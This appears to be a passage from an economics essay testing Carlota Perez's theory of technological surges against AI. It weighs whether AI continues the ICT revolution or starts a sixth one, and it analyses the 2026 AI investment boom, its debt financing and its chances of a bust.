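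Electricity came during the age of steel and heavy engineering. Electric trams allowed cities to spread, and electric power and strong steel cables made skyscrapers possible. Perez counts electrical engineering from the 1890s onward as one branch of a larger revolution, alongside metallurgy, chemicals and shipbuilding. She admits that electricity looked like a revolution itself, but electrical equipment needed cheap steel.

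Bessemer steel appeared in the 1860s, midway through the age of steam and railways. It replaced iron, which was brittle and rusted easily, and engines became much faster and more powerful. Later methods of steelmaking, such as the open-hearth process, made steel cheap enough to become the key input of the third revolution.

AI could become part of the revolution that produced it, as plastics did, or prepare the next one, as steel did. Perez says electricity and the early computers were also forerunners, and she allows that AI could be another. The sixth revolution might combine AI with biotechnology and new materials, although she can also imagine all of these developing within an ICT golden age.

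The steel comparison complicates Perez's argument. She dates the third revolution from the opening of Carnegie's Bessemer steel plant in 1875. An observer in 1865 could correctly have said that Bessemer steel belonged to the age of railways, but ten years later it was at the centre of a new revolution. Similarly, Perez could have been right in 2024 that AI belonged to the fifth revolution, and AI could still begin a sixth by the mid-2030s.

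### Does dependence prove too much?

Every revolution on Perez's list after the first depended on technologies from earlier ones. Ford's factories needed steel and electric motors, and microprocessors need electricity. If a technology belonged to whichever revolution supplied its parts, mass production would belong to the age of steel, and nearly everything since 1771 would belong to the Industrial Revolution.

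Her treatment of electricity has the same weakness. Electrical equipment and cars both needed cheap steel, yet she makes electrical engineering a branch of the third revolution and puts the car at the centre of the fourth.

Perez's premise about mental work also doesn't show whether AI begins a sixth revolution or continues the fifth. Her contrast implies that the first four revolutions all mechanised mainly manual work, so two different revolutions could both mechanise mental work. She criticised Brynjolfsson and McAfee for dividing history into only two machine ages. If that division is too coarse to tell the earlier revolutions apart, it is also too coarse to show that AI and the microprocessor belong to the same one.

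Perez gives a better argument in her interview with Lebdioui. She says a set of technologies is a revolution if it can raise productivity and cut costs across the economy, draws on related knowledge and skills, and provides a new infrastructure that greatly expands markets. She uses the second feature to explain why green technologies are not a revolution. Being an expert in solar power doesn't make someone an expert in wind power, whereas knowledge of microelectronics, computers, software, the internet or AI helps with understanding the others.

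Chip designers still learn from what AI developers need, and AI developers adapt their models to new chips. Steelmakers and oil refiners learned much less from each other. This exchange is a much better reason to group AI with the ICT revolution than their shared origins, because it concerns how the technologies develop now.

However, shared knowledge also connected the ICT revolution with the one before it. Engineers had been making transistors and integrated circuits well before 1971, but Perez treats the computers of the 1950s and 1960s as forerunners and begins the revolution with the microprocessor. Someone could similarly treat the digital economy as the background to AI, and the transformer as the equivalent of the microprocessor. To decide between these views, we need to apply the rest of her definition.

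### Cheap inference and data centres

If AI is at the centre of a sixth revolution, the obvious candidate for its key input is cheap inference. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. Firms buy it by the token, as they buy electricity by the kilowatt-hour.

Inference largely meets three of Perez's four conditions for a key input. A fixed level of performance has become much cheaper, nearly every industry has some use for inference, and it can make workers faster at particular tasks.

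The remaining condition, a supply that looks inexhaustible, is the hardest to meet. Suppliers of inference compete for scarce chips, memory and grid connections. A manager deciding whether to give most of a department's work to AI agents can't be sure that computing will be as affordable in three years. The shortage may well be temporary, but the condition depends on what firms expect when they invest.

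Inference is a reasonable candidate for a new key input, even though it runs on microchips, the key input of the fifth revolution. Perez counts coal and steel as the key inputs of two different revolutions, although steelmakers used a great deal of coal. Cheaper chips also explain only a small part of the fall in AI's price.

The case for a new infrastructure is weaker. In Perez's definition, a revolution's infrastructure usually makes transport or communication much faster, more reliable and cheaper. Railways and the internet let firms reach customers they couldn't reach before. A data centre produces inference, which customers receive over the existing internet. In her scheme, that makes data centres a motive branch, like oil refineries.

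Perez lists universal electricity as an infrastructure of the fourth revolution, although power lines carried neither goods nor messages and the first ones dated from the third. This is the best argument for counting data centres as a new infrastructure, since by the same standard they might qualify if they supplied inference to every workplace. But they would still have to open up new markets for other industries, and so far they have mainly sold a new service through an existing network.

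It is too early to judge the paradigm. A software company where a few engineers direct many AI agents may be an early example, but most firms have so far added AI to their existing ways of working. That isn't strong evidence against a new revolution, because in 1981, ten years after the microprocessor, few managers had adopted the flat networks that Perez now associates with the ICT revolution.

### The published case for a sixth revolution

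The most careful research supporting a new revolution is by Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues, who used patents to study whether AI is creating a new technological paradigm or extending the ICT one. They found that AI innovation had spread from the core ICT industries to services outside ICT. It had also become less concentrated, and the ranking of leading innovators had changed, mostly because of newcomers and young and small applicants. They also found that AI helped generate and accelerate further innovations.

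All of these features accompanied major new paradigms in the past. Damioli and colleagues conclude that AI may bring a paradigm shift "or, at least, a major radical transformation within the ICT paradigm". The second possibility is close to Perez's view, so their results don't rule it out.

Patents are also better evidence of who invents than of who controls an industry. A small firm can patent a new use for a language model while renting all its computing from Amazon or Microsoft. And patents reveal little about infrastructure or the organisation of work, both essential parts of Perez's definition.

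In *Understanding Technological Revolutions*, Burnett makes the bolder claim that AI is the core of a sixth surge, based on the test of a cheap input. The argument is fairly convincing for inference, but a revolution also needs an infrastructure and a paradigm.

Another argument is that the ICT revolution is nearly over. *29 June 2022. Innovation* (2022), from the newsletter Just Two Things, says that deployment began after the dot-com crash, as Perez's original model predicts, and was close to its end by 2022. Google, Amazon and Facebook all started in the years around the crash and went on to dominate. Late in a surge, the newsletter adds, regulators begin to deal with the technology's side effects, as they did for cars with seat belts and drink-driving, and people rearrange their lives around the technology, as they did when supermarkets moved out of town.

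On this account, Perez has failed to recognise deployment because she expects it to be fair. Just Two Things replies that the deployment of steel and electricity, which it dates from 1893 to 1908, was a time of extreme inequality and violent labour disputes. The Liberal government's welfare reforms in Britain began only in 1906, when that period was almost over. The ICT revolution may likewise have produced plenty of wealth that was not widely shared.

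This is a serious challenge to Perez because it uses one of her own golden ages as evidence against her theory. But it doesn't show that AI is the sixth revolution. The newsletter, written five months before ChatGPT appeared, predicted the next surge for the late 2020s and named biotechnology or new materials as the most likely candidates.

Perez (2021), in *A Sustainable Golden Age Could Lie Ahead*, says that a new revolution comes together only when the previous one is exhausted. We can apply this test to AI only if we already know whether AI is part of ICT. If it is, the rush to invest in AI shows that the ICT revolution still has plenty of opportunities left, but if AI is something new, the same rush shows investors leaving a mature industry for a better one.

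By Perez's full definition, AI currently fits better in the fifth revolution, mainly because it shares knowledge and infrastructure with older digital industries. But the evidence is also consistent with AI being a forerunner of the next one, as Bessemer steel was in the 1860s.

### An investment boom with two explanations

Fortune (2026) reports projections of $800 billion to $1 trillion a year in AI investment for the next few years, or 2 to 3 percent of GDP. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion combined in 2026, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, published by Fortune in October.

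Kedrosky (2026), in *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong*, argues that most Western bubbles have had one or more of four causes: credit, government, property and technology. The AI boom has all four, and he thinks perhaps only the railway boom compares. He adds that the AI boom is larger, which is true in money but not as a share of the economy. At its peak in the 1840s, British railway investment was more than twice the upper estimate for AI as a share of national income.

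Much of the money for the AI build-out is now borrowed or promised in advance. By October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to thirty years and some items unrelated to AI. Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

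In late November the Bank of England warned that this borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said share prices still looked stretched on some measures despite recent falls.

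In a simplified example of "circular" financing, a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on renting the cloud company's data centres. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026) summarises a Foreign Affairs essay by the investor Ruchir Sharma, who considers this one of the boom's main weaknesses. He also expects leases and other obligations that don't appear as ordinary debt to add about $3 trillion over the next decade. Sharma thinks the technology is real, but that higher long-term interest rates could cut off the money.

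Losses could then spread beyond technology shares. EconoFact describes how American railway companies borrowed heavily to build new lines, until they were offering more bonds than investors wanted to buy. Many of the companies went bankrupt, causing one of New York's biggest banks to fail, and the panic of 1873 followed. New Left Review quotes a similar concern from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, that hidden borrowing could spread losses from AI shares to credit markets.

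Perez's theory can explain all this in two ways. In the first, AI has begun a sixth surge, and investors with too few good uses for their money in older digital businesses have moved it into AI. In the second, the AI boom is another frenzy before the fifth revolution's golden age, after the crashes of 2000 and 2008 failed to bring reform. *Take shelter! The wave of AI mania is about to break* (Labia, 2026) lists record borrowing, circular earnings, soaring valuations and rising interest rates as signs of a late-stage mania. They may well be signs of one, but they would look much the same whether AI has begun a sixth revolution or is continuing the fifth.

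The identity of the investors is more informative. In Perez's pattern, established firms hold back at the start of a surge, while new firms need outside money. OpenAI and Anthropic fit this pattern, but the companies that pay for most of the data centres are among the biggest winners of the ICT revolution, which suggests that AI continues the fifth revolution.

Wladawsky-Berger quotes Thompson's point that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Facebook were growing by reinvesting their own profits. This was a good argument in 2021 that deployment had begun, because Perez associates reinvested profits with production capital and deployment. It is weaker now that some of these companies need to sell bonds to fund their expansion.

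The timing doesn't fit either explanation well. By Perez's dates, the first crisis came between 15 and 29 years after each revolution began. If the sixth began with the transformer in 2017, a crisis would be due between 2032 and 2046, so a crash in 2027 would be early. If AI continues the fifth, which began with the microprocessor in 1971, a crash in 2027 would come after 56 years, when the surge should be nearly over.

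### Three booms in four

William Gildea has studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries to see how often such booms end badly. He found about 200 booms that required a large physical buildout, such as a network or factories. Warren and Gildea (2026) report in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* that three in four of these ended in a bust. In those busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak.

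Taken at face value, this record implies that a new buildout boom has a 75 percent chance of a bust and about a 38 percent chance of a fall in share prices of 58 percent or more. These are only starting estimates, because the cases include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s, whose customers and costs were very different from AI's. The estimates also depend on which episodes count as booms, and people may be more likely to remember a period of heavy investment as a boom if it ended in a crash.

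The AI boom resembles the past busts in that investors can buy shares in companies that do little except AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for the construction. But companies in the past busts built before they had paying customers, while Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue is already 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres in service.

That is good evidence that the data centres are not standing empty, but it is less reassuring about those still under construction. To cover the cost of all the data centres companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64 percent a year, to 2.7 times its current level. Together with the 143 percent, this implies that the yearly cost will almost quadruple. If revenue grew by 40 percent a year instead, it would cover about 73 percent of the cost. Companies could still reduce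 the gap by cancelling orders for undelivered chips.

The 143 percent also depends on where the revenue comes from. If part of it is money that investors gave to AI developers, that part could disappear as soon as investors lost confidence, even if demand from ordinary customers had not fallen. An estimate that counted only what final users pay would better indicate whether the boom can support itself.

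A bust would be very weak evidence about whether a sixth revolution had begun. Bicycles and nuclear power both had booms that collapsed, yet nobody thinks either was a technological revolution in Perez's sense. Avoiding a bust would not prove Perez wrong about AI either, since about one in four buildout booms avoided one.

Perez's usual consolation, that a mania leaves useful infrastructure behind, is only partly true of data centres. Their buildings and power connections can last for decades, as railway embankments did, but their chips go out of date within a few years. Storm expects the end of the boom to cause serious social and financial damage. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) argues that the damage will probably be greater the longer the investment and financial engineering continue.

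### What Perez said and what others added

Many writers use Perez's theory to explain the AI boom without mentioning that she places AI in the fifth revolution. The best-known example is John Thornhill's August 2025 Financial Times column, *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI*, which Perez's website lists among its top stories. In the column, AI is in the installation period, so a crash will come before its golden age.

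Thornhill made that placement. In an interview with Lebdioui published two months later, Perez called AI "the latest addition" to the information technology revolution. She says the world is in a long installation period or at its turning point, but she means the installation of ICT, and the golden age she hopes for is also one of ICT as a whole.

Perez expects financial trouble, but her warnings don't imply that AI has begun a new surge. She told Lebdioui that a crisis was in the making, with world debt at almost four times global GDP. An August 2025 article by Matheus Silva, also listed on her website, reports her view that crashes have marked every cycle of innovation and that what we are experiencing today "is no different".

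The website also quotes Jacob Weisberg, who wrote in The New York Review of Books that Perez had linked major bubbles to the early stages of general purpose technologies, but her theory links them to technological revolutions. The difference matters because, in her view, AI can be extremely useful and still belong to the middle of a revolution that began decades ago.

Battelle (2025), in *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?*, follows Perez more closely. He now thinks AI may be the turning point of the current revolution. For about ten years he had assumed that the internet was well into deployment, which would suggest that AI begins the next revolution. He argues that the first half of the ICT revolution turned the world into data, and that AI could let everyone make use of that data. This changes the meaning of "turning point", which for Perez is a crisis in which governments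 reform institutions, something no technology can do for them.

### What each reading predicts

A crash would fit every reading, so the useful predictions are about what happens after it. The table includes the view that the ICT revolution has already had its deployment period.

| Reading | What should follow | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI begins a sixth surge | Inference becomes cheap and plentiful, and industries far from computing reorganise around it over several decades | AI remains mainly a feature of existing software and internet services |
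| The fifth surge still awaits its golden age | Governments restrain finance, and AI spreads with other digital technologies in a period of widely shared growth | Governments carry out thorough reforms and no such period follows |
| The fifth surge is nearly over | Returns in digital industries fall, and investors move to biotechnology or new materials | Digital industries, including AI, keep growing quickly for decades |

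The first and third readings can both be true, because in Perez's scheme a new surge begins while the old one is still maturing. Investors might move from ordinary software to drugs and materials designed with AI. We could then describe AI as the last great product of the fifth revolution or one of the first of the sixth, and Perez's comparison with steel would fit both descriptions.

Perez's own reading will be the hardest to test soon, because it depends on reforms that governments may never carry out. She acknowledges that the installation period and the turning point have both already lasted longer than in any earlier revolution. She cites the rise of populism and of giant monopolies as typical of a turning point. But in the 2024 article she says that job losses in a revolution's early decades also make populism more likely, so we can't use it to tell which stage we are in.

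### What Perez wants governments to do

Perez thinks the question matters because governments have different tasks at different stages. Early in a revolution nobody knows which uses of the new technology will succeed, so the state lets financial markets pay for experiments. Once the potential is clear and social stability is at risk, the state has to set a direction.

Since she places us at the second stage, she wants governments to act now. She thinks they should subsidise investment that moves technology in a greener direction, and regulate industries and platforms that cause known harms. Above all, they should reconnect finance with the real economy, so that investors earn more by funding useful production than by trading assets. She compares the task with the reforms that followed the 1930s, which included the welfare state and a new international monetary system.

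The reforms before earlier golden ages required enough tax revenue and competent officials, as Perez told Lebdioui. The reforms also helped businesses by giving them more customers.

Few of these proposals are specific to AI. Perez argues that if finance stays unregulated and detached from the real economy, AI is unlikely to make society fairer or more sustainable, however good the models become.

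Battelle suspects that technology leaders have an interest in arguing that AI is just beginning a new age, because a government that believes this may be more willing to deregulate. That is a reason to examine their arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong.

The policies suited to a sixth revolution and to a continuing fifth also overlap. Perez told Lebdioui that even at the start of a revolution, the state must protect people who lose their jobs and skills as well as make experiments easier. If AI begins a sixth revolution, it does so in an economy that the largest firms of the fifth already dominate. A government could reasonably leave room for new AI firms to experiment while it regulates the monopolies that supply their computing power and limits bank lending for building more capacity.
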